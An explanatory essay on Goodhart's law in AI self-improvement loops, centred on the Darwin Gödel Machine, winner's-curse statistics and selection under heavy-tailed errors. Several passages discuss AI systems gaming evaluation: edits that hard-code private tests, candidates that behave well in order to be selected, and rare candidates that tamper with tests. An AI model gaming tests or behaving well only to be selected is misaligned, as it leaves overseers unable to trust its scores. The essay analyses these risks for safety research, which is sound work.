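# Regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart effects in recursive self-improvement

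## What are the four Goodhart effects, and where does each enter a system that selects its own successors?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it to guide decisions. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. People have since applied it to exam results, executive bonuses and machine learning.

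Goodhart's law bears on self-improving AI because a program that rewrites itself usually cannot measure directly whether the new version is better, so it has to run tests and rely on the score. A self-improvement loop is a process in which a system makes changed versions of itself, called candidates, scores them, and builds the next round on those it keeps. The goal, written G, is what the designers want the selection to improve, and nobody can observe it directly. The proxy score, written M, is the measured number used in its place to choose among candidates. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which M and G diverge under selection: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

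### The Darwin Gödel Machine, step by step

Each effect is easier to locate in a concrete system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding program that edits its own code and tests the result. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2007, a theoretical design that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite helps. Zhang and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice and use benchmark results instead. Their program therefore judges changes by a metric, M, without proof that they improve the goal, G.

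The system starts from a single coding agent, a language model plus Python code that gives the model its prompt and two tools. One tool runs shell commands, and the other views and overwrites files. This agent is the first entry in an archive. A run lasts 80 iterations, and each iteration makes one new agent.

The system begins each iteration by choosing a parent from the archive. Any agent without a perfect score can be chosen, with probability proportional to a weight that is the product of two factors. The first factor rises with the agent's benchmark score α along a steep S-curve, 1/(1 + exp(−10(α − 0.5))). The second is 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of working children the agent already has. A childless agent that solves half the tasks therefore has a weight of 0.5, and one that solves a fifth of them has a weight of about 0.05, so the better scorer is roughly ten times as likely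 to become a parent. Once it has nine working children, the better scorer's weight also falls to 0.05.

A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, then diagnoses a task that the parent failed. It reads the parent's code, the log of the task, the parent's attempted fix, and the benchmark's private tests and their results. It proposes one improvement, with instructions to make the change useful for coding in general and not specific to one repository. The parent writes the proposed change into its own code, and the edited copy is the child.

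Testing runs in stages because it is expensive. The main benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from open-source Python projects. Zhang and colleagues estimate that running 60 of its tasks costs about $350 and a whole run of the loop about $22,000. The child first gets 10 tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it gets 50 more. If it solves over 40 per cent of those 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive, it gets another 140. The final score covers all 200 tasks, so any luck that helped a child qualify for the last 140 stays in the score, where the first 60 have 30 per cent of the weight. These evaluation tasks are the selection set, because their scores decide what the loop builds on. The first 60 are also rather narrow, with 35 from the web framework Django and 25 from the documentation tool Sphinx.

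Any child that compiles and can still edit code enters the archive, however badly it scores. The score matters later, when the system chooses parents and when it picks the best agent at the end. Selection pressure, meaning how strongly the score determines what survives, is therefore weaker here than in a loop that keeps only the winner. This pressure generally increases with the number of candidates, the strictness of the cut and the number of rounds.

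During a run, the language models are not retrained, and the agents cannot change the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents. Only the code around the models (prompts, tools and the order of work) evolves. Within those limits, the best score on SWE-bench rose from 20 to 50 per cent.

### What the score stands in for

This loop aims to improve agents' ability to do real programming tasks and to make better successors. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that the benchmark reflects both abilities. They argue that changing one's own code is itself a coding task, so an agent that gets better at fixing other people's repositories should also get better at modifying its own code.

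I̶n̶ this system the argument is fairly good, partly for a reason that has to do with the division of labour.

The o1 model decides what to change, and the agent only has to carry out the change, which is close to what SWE-bench tests. If the agents did their own diagnosis, the score would cover less of what it takes to make a good successor. Even so, two of the best agent's ancestors (at iterations 4 and 56) scored lower than their parents. Noise may explain those dips, but the score may also differ from how good an ancestor an agent makes. Zhang and colleagues treat benchmark gains as "necessary but insufficient" signs of progress, and they warn that a benchmark that leaves out safety or robustness could let misalignment grow over successive generations.

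### Goodhart's remark

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each tended to pick the monetary aggregate whose relation to national income had looked most stable. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregates the banks had picked. At a conference in Sydney that year Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" under pressure "for control purposes". *Goodhart’s law* (2018), a blog's repost of what appears to be his encyclopedia entry, gives this history and calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later supplied the more familiar wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

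### The four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant turn the remark into a small formal model. A regulator wants states with a high value of the goal G but sees only the metric M, so it permits only states where M reaches a threshold c. In a system that selects its own successors, the states are candidate agents, and the regulator is the procedure that tests and chooses them, together with the people who wrote it.

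The regressional effect comes from noise. It is modeled as M = G + normal(μ, σ²), where M is the measure, G is the goal, and the last term is random error. A candidate with a very high M probably has both a high G and a lucky error, so its G is likely to fall short of its M. The language models in the Darwin Gödel Machine sample their answers with some randomness, so an agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The child with the highest score in the archive on 60 tasks is therefore likely to be both good and lucky. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

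In the extremal effect, selection pushes candidates into a region where the old relation between M and G no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two routes. The measure may be a simplification that fits well only where people first checked it, as when a straight line approximates a curve over a short stretch. They write this as M = G(s) + G′(s), where the second term is an error that depends on the state s. Or the relation itself may change at some point a:

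- G = M + x, where M ≤ a
- G = M + y, where M > a

If a = 40, x = 0 and y = −10, a candidate that scores 40 has a G of 40, and one that scores 45 has a G of only 35. Something similar could happen with the 60 Django and Sphinx tasks. While agents are weak, the changes that help on these tasks (finding the right file, replacing one line instead of the whole file) help on most code. Once those changes are in place, the ones that still raise the score might suit these two projects but get in the way elsewhere.

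The causal effect arises when the regulator acts on the system to raise the measure M by a path that does not run through the goal G. The regulator can change a shared cause of both, as when a teacher drills pupils in test-taking and two tests then agree less than before. It can also change something between them on the causal chain, or set the measure directly, as when a teacher alters the grades. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, ability normally raises the score by producing patches that pass the tests. But o1 reads the private tests before it proposes a change, and a proposal that hard-coded what those tests check would produce passing patches without improving ability. Zhang and colleagues raise this possibility and found no sign of it when they inspected logs and modifications by hand, which is more reassuring about crude cases than subtle ones.

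The adversarial effect requires another agent with its own goal. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, the regulator selects on M_R = G_R + X, its goal plus an error X. The agent knows this and selects on M_A = G_A · X, its own goal times the same error. If X varies around zero, M_A carries no information about G_A across all states. But X tends to be positive in the states the regulator picks, and in those states M_A and G_A rise together. The regulator's choice therefore lets the agent advance its goal with only weak selection of its own. In another group of cases, called "cobra effects", the regulator gives the agent an incentive to raise M, and the agent does so in a way the regulator did not foresee. The name comes from a (perhaps legendary) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras.

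A candidate in the loop would fit the adversarial description if it solved benchmark tasks well in order to pass some feature of itself on to later generations. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in their agents, so this case is hypothetical for their system.

### Selection, intervention and other agents

The four effects differ in what they require. Regressional and extremal effects need only selection among given candidates. When the loop picks the highest scorer out of ten finished agents, it changes neither their abilities nor their scores, so the problem lies entirely in which agent it picks. A causal effect needs an intervention that alters a candidate in order to move its score. An adversarial effect needs another party that has an aim and can respond to the selection.

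The Darwin Gödel Machine selects agents when it chooses parents, promotes children to the 200-task test and names the best agent, so regressional and extremal effects enter at those steps. It also intervenes when it diagnoses an agent's failures on the benchmark and edits the agent in response, which is where the causal effect enters.

The distinction is less clear than this suggests. If a loop made its changes at random and one of them happened to exploit a quirk in the grading, selection would favour that child even though nobody had aimed at the quirk. Manheim and Garrabrant cover this with a case in which the measure M depends on the goal G and on another cause X that the regulator ignored, so that M ~ normal(X + G, σ²). They count the result as a worsened regressional effect if X behaves like ordinary noise, and as an extremal effect if it does not. The same quirk therefore falls under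 different headings depending on how the candidate came to exploit it. The distinction matters because random edits can find the quirk only by chance, whereas a model that has read the tests can target it directly.

It is also not always obvious who counts as another agent. Manheim and Garrabrant note that a teacher who alters grades is a causal case only if the teacher is the regulator. If the teacher works under a regulator and has other goals, the case is adversarial. The same question applies to the language model that proposes edits. An edit that games the tests is a causal effect if the model is just a component of the loop, but an adversarial one if the model has goals that the designers do not share.

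In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue that a large and sufficiently rich search space is bound to contain some elements that carry out adversarial strategies. A strong enough search can therefore find adversaries without outside help, even in a loop that builds all its own candidates. Python programs are certainly a rich enough space, but it is unclear whether 80 edits to one small agent search it hard enough, and Demski and Garrabrant don't estimate how often a search would find such elements. They also suggest a rough order in which the effects appear as optimisation gets stronger: regressional, then causal, then extremal, then adversarial. They offer no measurements to support this order, so it is best read as a conjecture.

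### Disputes about the taxonomy

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post, argues that the regressional effect is not Goodhart's law at all. If M and G are imperfectly correlated, but candidates with higher M have higher G on average all the way up, then M was an imperfect measure to begin with and gets no worse at the top. The post suggests keeping the name for failures beyond the error that any imperfect correlation produces.

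As history, this is probably right. Manheim and Garrabrant concede in a footnote that their categories "do not match what was originally discussed", and Goodhart's own later work also supports this reading. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models the law as manipulation. A statistician fits a prediction formula to unmanipulated data and publishes the formula. The people whose outcomes it will predict then shift their data, at a cost, to improve their predictions. With quadratic costs, a person shifts each input by β/c, where β is the input's weight in the formula and c sets how steeply the cost rises. This raises the prediction by β²/c. If β = 2 and c = 4, the shift is 0.5 and the gain is 1. The bias comes from people responding to the formula, not from noise, so it is an adversarial effect in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms.

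The objection is weaker than it seems for a self-improvement loop. Demski and Garrabrant point out that even under purely regressional conditions, an estimate that is unbiased over all candidates is biased for the candidate with the best estimate. The ranking still holds, so choosing the top scorer may still be the best available decision. But people use the top scorer's score to judge whether the loop is working, and that score is no longer reliable.

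The post considers the "adversarial" category too broad and suggests splitting it, for instance into rewards whose maximum lies in the wrong place, rewards whose local slopes mislead, and agents that corrupt the reporting of results. In its example of a misleading slope, a program learning to cross a room found mostly penalties there and no penalty for leaving, so it learned to walk out of bounds at once. A reply under the post, evidently by Manheim, grants that the adversarial category was less clear than the others and needed more work. He later took the view that every failure with several agents is a single-agent failure caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. On that view, an adversary is more someone who deliberately triggers the other three effects than a fourth mechanism.

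*On the strength of Goodhart's law*, by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, divides the subject differently and discusses formalisms that separate the cases where optimising a proxy still helps the goal from those where it does harm. Operators ultimately care which case they are in, but knowing this does not tell them which part of the loop to change, whereas sorting by mechanism does. If the best child's score is high by luck, the fault lies in the testing. If an edit has targeted the private tests, the proposer should not have seen them, and running the same tests more often will only confirm the false score. A candidate that behaves well in order to be selected may pass even tests that no proposer has seen. A single bad successor can belong to several categories, but each category calls for a repair to a different step of the loop.

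## Why does the best-scoring successor look better than it is?

The regressional effect can occur even when the test is sound and no candidate games it. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and someone estimates the value of each with an error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of one. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85 because picking the highest estimate means picking the one with the highest error. The example comes from *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) and is retold in the wiki entry *Optimizer's curse*. The paper is about decision analysis, where companies rank projects by estimated value, and it named the disappointment that follows when the chosen project is worth less than estimated.

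The curse weakens as the options' true values move further apart. If they are one error standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, and the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73 per cent of the time. At three standard deviations, the figures are 0.07 and 98 per cent. The original article gave the disappointment at one standard deviation as 0.22, but in a 2007 correction Smith and Winkler traced that figure to an error in their simulation. The curse therefore fades more slowly than they first thought. A self-improvement loop is vulnerable to it because the candidates are often small edits of the same parent and so are close together in ability.

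### How much of the winner's lead is real

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, apply this statistical model to systems that keep whatever scores better. The simplest version starts from M = G + noise and assumes that the candidates' errors are independent. It needs three quantities:

- s, the standard deviation of true ability among the candidates
- e, the standard deviation of the measurement error
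- κ, the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.03 for K = 4 and 1.77 for K = 16

Ability contributes variance s² to the scores, and luck contributes e². The two are independent, so their variances add, and the scores have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²). The winner's measured lead is the gap between the best of K scores and the mean of the candidates, which is κ√(s² + e²) on average. With normal distributions, a fraction s²/(s² + e²) of any measured lead is real on average. The winner's expected real lead is therefore κs²/√(s² + e²), which is κe²/√(s² + e²) less than the expected measured lead.

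If candidates have pass rates near 40 per cent, a single task has an error variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so e is √(0.24/50), or 6.93 points, on 50 tasks and 1.73 points on 800. With s at 3 points and K at 16, the winner on 50 tasks appears to be 13.4 points better than the average candidate but is really 2.1 points better, and the other 11.3 points are luck. On 800 tasks, the measured lead is 6.1 points and the real lead is 4.6.

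The same formulas give these leads, in points, for other numbers of candidates:

| K | κ | Measured, 50 tasks | Real, 50 tasks | Measured, 800 tasks | Real, 800 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 7.8 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 13.4 | 2.1 | 6.1 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.9 | 3.0 | 8.7 | 6.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.5 | 3.9 | 11.2 | 8.4 |

The overstatement grows slowly with K. On 50 tasks, going from 16 candidates to 1,000 raises it from 11.3 to 20.6 points. For large K, κ is roughly √(2 ln K), but this is much too high for small K (it gives 1.67 for K = 4). The share of the lead that is due to luck is e²/(s² + e²), which does not depend on K. It is 84 per cent on 50 tasks and 25 per cent on 800. Adding candidates therefore increases real improvement and luck in the same proportion, and when the test is short, most of the added lead is luck. Testing 1,000 candidates on 50 tasks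 takes 50,000 task runs and gives a real lead of 3.9 points, while testing 16 candidates on 800 tasks takes 12,800 runs and gives 4.6.

Animal breeders call this arithmetic the breeder's equation, R = h²S, where S is the selected animals' lead over the herd average, R is their offspring's lead, and h² is the heritability. If a farmer breeds only from the cows with the highest milk yield, the daughters beat the herd average by less than their mothers did, because part of the mothers' lead came from feed and luck. In the loop, h² is s²/(s² + e²). On 50 tasks it is 9/57, or 0.16, and multiplying this by the winner's measured lead of 13.4 gives the real lead of 2.1. The loop's operator can discover the shortfall only by testing the winner on other tasks, whereas the farmer sees it when the next generation grows up.

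Assuming independent errors is a simplification, since the candidates usually face the same tasks. An easy set of tasks raises all their scores, and an error they all share cannot affect which one wins. In Hu and Tang's experiments, between 40 and 56 per cent of the error variance in a measured gain was common to all the candidates in a round. If half of the error variance in the 50-task example were common, the winner's overstated lead over the other candidates would be 7.4 points instead of 11.3, and its real lead would be 2.8.

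### Why the top scorer is still the best choice

Correcting for this effect doesn't change which candidate to choose. The best estimate of a candidate's true ability is the group average plus h² times the candidate's measured lead over that average. In the 50-task example, a candidate that scores 10 points above the average has an expected real lead of 1.6 points, and one that scores 5 points above it has an expected real lead of 0.8. Every lead shrinks by the same factor, so the order stays the same. Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian adjustments of this kind and describe them as "disciplined skepticism".

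However, if candidates take tests of different lengths, a lower scorer can have a higher expected true pass rate. Suppose the average is again 40 per cent and s is 3 points. A candidate that scores 52 per cent on 60 tasks has an expected true pass rate of 42.2 per cent, while one that scores 50 per cent on 200 tasks has an expected rate of 44.3 per cent. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive mixes 60-task and 200-task scores, although its staged testing limits the problem.

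A loop can estimate its shrinkage factor from its logs. The spread of measured gains within a round reflects both differences in ability and noise, and the loop can estimate the noise from how often two candidates disagree on individual tasks. Hu and Tang tried this on 16-item tests. The winners' measured advantages exceeded their real ones by 5.0 points on average, and the correction brought the two averages to within 0.6 points of each other. The estimate from any single run was quite imprecise, so the correction is more reliable for the average of many winners than for a particular one.

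### When accepting the winner does harm

After comparing candidates, a loop also needs a rule for whether the best one should replace the incumbent, the version it currently keeps. The usual rule, greedy acceptance, replaces the incumbent whenever the best candidate scores higher. This works badly when most proposals make the system worse.

That seems to be common. Hu and Tang had small Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions for classifying questions, classifying messages from bank customers, and solving school mathematics problems. Each round produced four rewrites, and in some runs Hu and Tang also scored every rewrite on 600 held-out items. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4 to 39 per cent of rewrites improved on the current instruction, and the mean effect ranged from −0.2 to −13.5 points depending on the setting. Using larger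 models to propose rewrites changed these figures little. This isn't very surprising, since there are more ways to damage an instruction that works reasonably well than to improve it.

Suppose that, in the example with s = 3 and K = 16, the mean true effect of a proposal, μ, is −4 points and the incumbent's true pass rate is known exactly. On 50 tasks, the best candidate's measured gain averages −4 + 13.4 = 9.4 points, so greedy acceptance installs it almost every time, even though its true effect averages −4 + 2.1 = −1.9 points. With the same proposals and 800 tasks, the best candidate's measured gain averages 2.1 points and its true effect averages 0.6, a slight improvement over the incumbent.

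Extra candidates can make this worse. With one proposal per round and 50 tasks, the greedy rule accepts about 30 per cent of the time, and the expected loss is 0.8 points per round. With 16 proposals, it accepts nearly always, and the expected loss rises to 1.9 points. Each round's winner is the best choice among the 16 proposals, but keeping the incumbent would be better on average.

The remedy is to demand a larger measured gain. If a candidate's measured gain is x, its expected true effect is μ + h²(x − μ). This is positive only when

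x > −μe²/s²

With μ = −4 and s = 3, the threshold is 4 × 48/9 = 21.3 points on 50 tasks and 4 × 3/9 = 1.3 points on 800. The best of 16 candidates would clear it in fewer than 1% of rounds with 50 tasks and in nearly two-thirds of rounds with 800. The 50-task test is therefore close to useless for these proposals, and keeping the incumbent is almost always the sensible policy when using it.

An ordinary significance test sets a different threshold from this rule because it considers only e. At the 5 per cent level, a one-sided test would require 11.4 points on 50 tasks, which is too lenient here, and 2.8 points on 800 tasks, which is too strict. Greedy acceptance uses a threshold of zero, which is right only if μ is zero. If proposals help on average, the threshold is negative, and the loop should accept even a candidate that scores slightly worse than the incumbent.

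The sign of μ can change within one run. For the smallest Qwen model on question classification, Hu and Tang's pilot runs gave μ = 5.6 and s = 8.6 points for the first round, and μ = −9.4 and s = 7.1 for later ones. Suppose the test has 16 items and the error variance is 0.1 per item, which is within the range they observed. The threshold is then about −5 points in the first round and about +12 in later ones. Each item is worth 6.25 points, so a later rewrite would need a net gain of two items.

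Accepting only changes that raise the test score adds to the exaggeration. Suppose a change lowers the true score by e points, one standard deviation of the test's error. The error averages zero over all tests, but the loop accepts the change only when the error is large enough to outweigh the loss, and in those cases it averages 1.53e. On the 50-task test that is 10.6 points, so a change that lowers the true score by about 7 points shows an average gain of nearly 4 when it is accepted.

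I̲t̲ would be natural to expect the Bayes threshold to improve real loops, but so far it has not.

In a pre-registered comparison with 16-item tests, a version of the threshold rule calibrated on pilot runs ended 2.1 ± 1.1 points below greedy acceptance, averaged over 32 pairs of complete runs. The rule is optimal for a single decision when μ and s are known and no earlier decision has used the same tasks. These runs reused their tasks from round to round and took μ and s from pilots, one of which rested on a single run. The threshold therefore explains well when greedy acceptance goes wrong, but it has not yet been shown to be a good replacement for it.

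### How well the model fits

Hu and Tang tested the formulas by dividing their 600 held-out items into two parts. They picked each round's best-scoring rewrite on one part and checked its real lead on the other, using 200 random divisions in each of nine settings. The model's predicted ratio of real to measured lead differed from the observed ratio by 0.064 on average. This error fell to 0.034 when they replaced the normal distribution of true effects with the one they had observed. Occasional disastrous rewrites gave the observed distribution a long lower tail, which makes the normal model overstate how reliable scores are. With 16 items, the best-scoring rewrite's real lead was 1 to 51 per cent of its measured lead.

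This test used effects that an ordinary loop cannot observe, so the first acceptances in ordinary loops provide a harder test. With 16 items, the measured gain at these acceptances exceeded the true gain by 9.1 points on average, and the model predicted 9.0. The model gets the size of the effect about right, but the agreement is partly due to averaging, and the model is a poor guide to a single case. The observed excess was 1.9 points against a predicted 5.9 in one setting, and 12.9 against a predicted 7.0 in another, with each observed figure based on four to six acceptances.

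### The gap on Polyglot

Zhang and colleagues tested the Darwin Gödel Machine, which uses real coding agents, on SWE-bench and on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages. In the Polyglot run, if an agent solved more than 40 per cent of 10 initial tasks, they tested it on 50 more, picked at random from the full benchmark. Because they were picked at random, the tasks used for selection should be typical of the rest. This makes the Polyglot run better for detecting the regressional effect than the SWE-bench run, in which a large share of the tasks came from Django and Sphinx.

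After 80 iterations, the best agent scored 38.0 per cent on the 50 selection tasks and 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark, up from the starting agent's 14.0 and 14.2 per cent. The gain was therefore 7.5 points larger on the selection tasks (24.0) than on the full benchmark (16.5).

The full benchmark includes the 50 selection tasks, so the agent's score on it understates the gap. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark has 225 tasks, so a score of 30.7 per cent means the agent solved 69. If it solved the same 19 selection tasks both times, it solved 50 of the other 175, or 28.6 per cent. Its selection score of 38 per cent would then be inflated by 9.4 points.

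The run is consistent with a winner's curse but can't establish one, because the gap could be due to chance. A score of 38 per cent on 50 tasks has a standard error of √(0.38 × 0.62/50), or 6.9 points. The difference between the scores on those 50 tasks and on the other 175 has a standard error of about 7.4 points, so the gap is only 1.3 standard errors. An agent not selected for its score would show a gap at least this large, in the same direction, about one time in ten.

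Results on tasks not used for selection show that much of the improvement is real. Under the same assumption about the selection tasks, the score on the other 175 tasks doubled from 14.3 to 28.6 per cent, a gain of more than three standard errors. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, whose tasks were not used to select it.

The model does not help much with the rest, because nobody has measured s for these agents. With 80 independent candidates, it predicts an overstatement of about 15 points if s is 3 and about 7 if s is 15. The number of candidates is also unclear, because some agents never reached the 50 tasks and many descended from other agents. Other effects could also contribute to the gap. The o1 model based its proposals on failures in the selection tasks, so some of its edits may suit those tasks better than other tasks.

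Zhang and colleagues also repeated the Polyglot experiment three times and obtained a mean of 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. This is evidence of stability, as they claim, but it is little evidence about inflation. The highest of many noisy scores varies less from run to run than a single score does, so a loop can overstate its result by a similar amount every time. Repeating the loop on the same 50 tasks also repeats any luck in the choice of tasks. Running the loop several times, each with a new random set of 50 tasks, and scoring each result on the remaining tasks would be more informative.

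*Hyperagents* (2026) describes a successor system that can also rewrite the procedure by which it proposes changes. In five runs with the same Polyglot setup, the median score rose from 14.0 to 34.0 per cent on the 50 selection tasks and from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The final gap of 7.3 points matches the original system's, but the starting agent already had a gap of 5.6 points before any selection, apparently because the 50 tasks were easier for it than the others. The selection tasks therefore overstate the gain by only 1.7 points. The final gap alone can be a misleading measure of the winner's curse, so comparing it with the starting agent's gap is worth the small extra effort.

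Liu and colleagues found no gap. In their system an agent edits itself after comparing its attempts at different tasks, or its attempt at a task with another agent's. Their best agent scored 93.2 per cent on a 60-task subset of Polyglot and 93.3 per cent on all 225 tasks. This is again a single run, and a score so near 100 per cent varies little by chance. The standard error on 60 tasks is about 3.3 points, less than half that of the Darwin Gödel Machine's run.

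## When does harder selection pick a worse successor?

When errors are normal, as in the 800-task example, extra candidates always bring some real improvement on average. Under the extremal effect, higher-scoring candidates are worse past a certain score, so a loop that searches harder ends up with a worse successor than one that stopped earlier.

### Two ways for a good measure to fail

The first form, which Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency, occurs when the measure is too simple. Suppose a learned judge scores answers by their length s, so M = s, because longer answers tended to be better in its training data. The goal is actually G = s − s²/20, but the training data only included answers with s below 1. At s = 1 the error is 0.05, which could easily pass for noise. At s = 10 the score is 10 but the goal peaks at 5, and by s = 20 the goal has fallen back to zero. The same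 curve holds over the whole range, so someone who measured short answers precisely enough could have found it.

Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate the second form, a change of regime, with a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for. Even an accurate model of how readings relate to storm damage below that speed fails above it, and more data from calm days would not help.

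Demski and Garrabrant compare the difference between regressional and extremal effects to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. An extremal effect can appear suddenly as a system becomes more powerful, which makes it harder to anticipate than a regressional one.

### Two correlated quantities in a disc

Garrabrant gives an example in which the measure is good almost everywhere but the search still goes wrong. Let M and G be normal with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of, say, 0.8. Suppose that only points in the disc M² + G² ≤ 9 are possible.

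Well inside the disc, the correlation determines what a high score means, and a candidate with M = 1 has an expected G of 0.8. Near the edge, the boundary takes over. A candidate with M = 3 must have G = 0, because no other point in the disc has that score. The expected goal therefore rises with the score and then falls:

| Score M | Share of candidates that score higher | Expected G at this score |
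|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 in 7 | 0.80 |
| 2.1 | 1 in 130 | 1.45 |
| 2.5 | 1 in 1,800 | 1.29 |
| 2.8 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.85 |
| 2.9 | 1 in a million | 0.58 |

Expected goal value peaks when the winner is chosen from about 130 candidates. The best of a million is worse than a candidate that scores only 1, and with enough sampling the winner approaches the point where the score is highest but the goal value is only average. Someone who examined 100 candidates would find a correlation of nearly 0.8 between score and goal value, and no sign of this decline.

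Real candidates face such boundaries, since an agent has a limited context window and a limited budget for each task. The highest-scoring agent may be one that uses its whole budget on whatever the score counts. The decline in this example is slow, however. It takes hundreds of candidates to reach the peak and far more to lose most of the gain.

### How large errors thin out

Harder selection can also lower the goal's value without any boundary, if large errors are common enough. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) model the score M as the goal G plus an independent error, and keep only candidates whose score exceeds a rising threshold. They call Goodhart's law weak if score and goal become uncorrelated among the remaining candidates, and strong if the correlation becomes negative.

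When errors are normally distributed, harder selection has a very weak effect on the correlation between score and goal among the top scorers. The correlation goes to zero as the cut tightens, but moving from the top 1 per cent to the top one in a million only about halves it. The expected value of the goal keeps rising.

When errors are exponentially distributed, the expected goal levels off as selection gets stricter. For example, if the goal is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error averages 0.1, the expected goal of the selected candidates stays at 0.90 for any cut above 1. An exponential error that exceeds any given amount exceeds it by 0.1 on average, so a stricter cut selects larger errors but leaves the distribution of goal values among the selected candidates unchanged.

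With a power law, large errors are much more common. If the goal is still uniform, the smallest error is 0.1, and the density of errors of size x falls as x^−3.5, then keeping the top 1 in 9 raises the expected goal from 0.50 to 0.90. Keeping the top 1 in 730 gives only 0.64, and keeping the top 1 in 88,000 gives 0.52, hardly better than picking at random.

The reason is that errors above a threshold x average 1.67x under this law. At a cut of 2, a candidate with a goal of 1 needs an error of at least 1 to pass, and those that pass score 2.67 on average. A candidate with a goal of 0 needs an error of at least 2, and those that pass average 3.33. So among the survivors, the worse candidates score higher on average. At a cut of 10, good candidates also have little advantage in getting through, because an error of at least 10 is not much less likely than an error of at least 9.

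If the goal and the error both follow power laws, the effect of harder selection depends on which has the thicker tail. If the goal does, the correlation between score and goal among top scorers approaches 1, and harder selection is safe. If the error's tail is sufficiently thicker, the correlation turns negative, though this can require very hard selection. In one numerical example from El-Mhamdi and Hoang, the harm begins only around the top 1 in 4 million.

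They also offer a rule of thumb for power-law errors. If the score and the goal have correlation ρ, selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counter-productive. This threshold is about the top half for ρ = 0.9 and the top 14 per cent for ρ = 0.99. The rule looks too cautious to use as a stopping point. In the example above, where ρ is 0.89, keeping the top half gives an expected goal of 0.74, while the best cut gives 0.90.

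### When the error depends on the goal

Assuming that a candidate's test error is independent of its ability is convenient but unjustified in a self-improvement loop. An edit that only improves the test score often replaces one that would have added ability, and then the candidates whose scores most overstate their ability tend to be less able.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe a worst case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, yet the expected goal falls without limit as the selection cutoff rises. The tail of the error is thickest where the goal is worst, so the most extreme scores come from the worst candidates. Comparing the average size of errors among good and bad candidates would not reveal the problem.

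Their simulation of a recommendation system is less extreme and perhaps more instructive. The measure accurately reflected what a simulated user liked but underestimated how much past recommendations would change the user's tastes. Across 100,000 versions of the recommender, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version that scored highest on the measure had a goal value of 986, but the best available was 56,539.

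*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the theory's independence assumption and refines its labels. Goodhart's law is now benign if the correlation among top scorers vanishes but the goal still rises to its maximum, weak if the goal levels off below its maximum, and strong if the goal falls to its minimum. Normally distributed errors are benign, which describes them better than "weak" because selection keeps working.

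For normal variables, dependence changes only the rate. If a is the variance of the goal, b that of the error and c their covariance, the expected goal above a high cut m is roughly

m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

In the 800-task example, a is 9 and b is 3, so the share of the score that is real is 0.75 when c is 0. It falls to 0.69 when c is 2 and rises to 0.88 when c is −2. The theorem requires a to exceed b. With only 50 tasks, b is 48, so this condition fails, and a covariance below −9 would make higher scorers worse on average. Because this would hold across the whole range of scores, a modest check on ordinary candidates would expose the test as bad.

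With heavy tails, dependence matters much more. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case where the goal is exponential with mean 1 and a low goal makes a large error likely. If the smallest error is 1 and the density of errors falls as x^−3, the expected goal above a cut of 10 is about 1/100. If the density falls as x^−4, it is about 1/1,000. A thinner tail lowers the expected goal here, the reverse of what happens under independence, because only a candidate with a tiny goal can then produce a large error. Excessive selection therefore drives the goal to its minimum, whereas under independence it only returned the goal to its average.

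These theorems are about limits, in cases the researchers chose because they were tractable, and a loop that compares 16 candidates is far from a limit. In practice, the theorems are most useful as a warning that even a very high correlation measured on ordinary candidates does not establish what happens among the highest-scoring ones.

### Rare strategies that score without ability

A pass rate lies between 0 and 100 per cent, so its error cannot follow a power law. Its sampling noise is also close to normal when the test has many tasks. These two properties might seem to make a loop that selects on a benchmark safe from everything described above.

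Rare candidates that score high without being capable, for instance by tampering with the test, take the place of the heavy tail. On 800 tasks the noise has a standard deviation of 1.73 points, so it almost never produces an error of 40 points. If one candidate in 1,000 passes the tests by a trick, errors of 40 points occur once in 1,000 candidates. This is a change of regime, because nearly all candidates above some score use the trick, while those below it are ordinary ones of varying ability.

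The chance that at least one of K candidates is of this kind is 1 − 0.999^K, which is 1 per cent with 10 candidates, 10 per cent with 100 and 63 per cent with 1,000. If such a candidate always wins when present, this is also the chance that the loop picks one.

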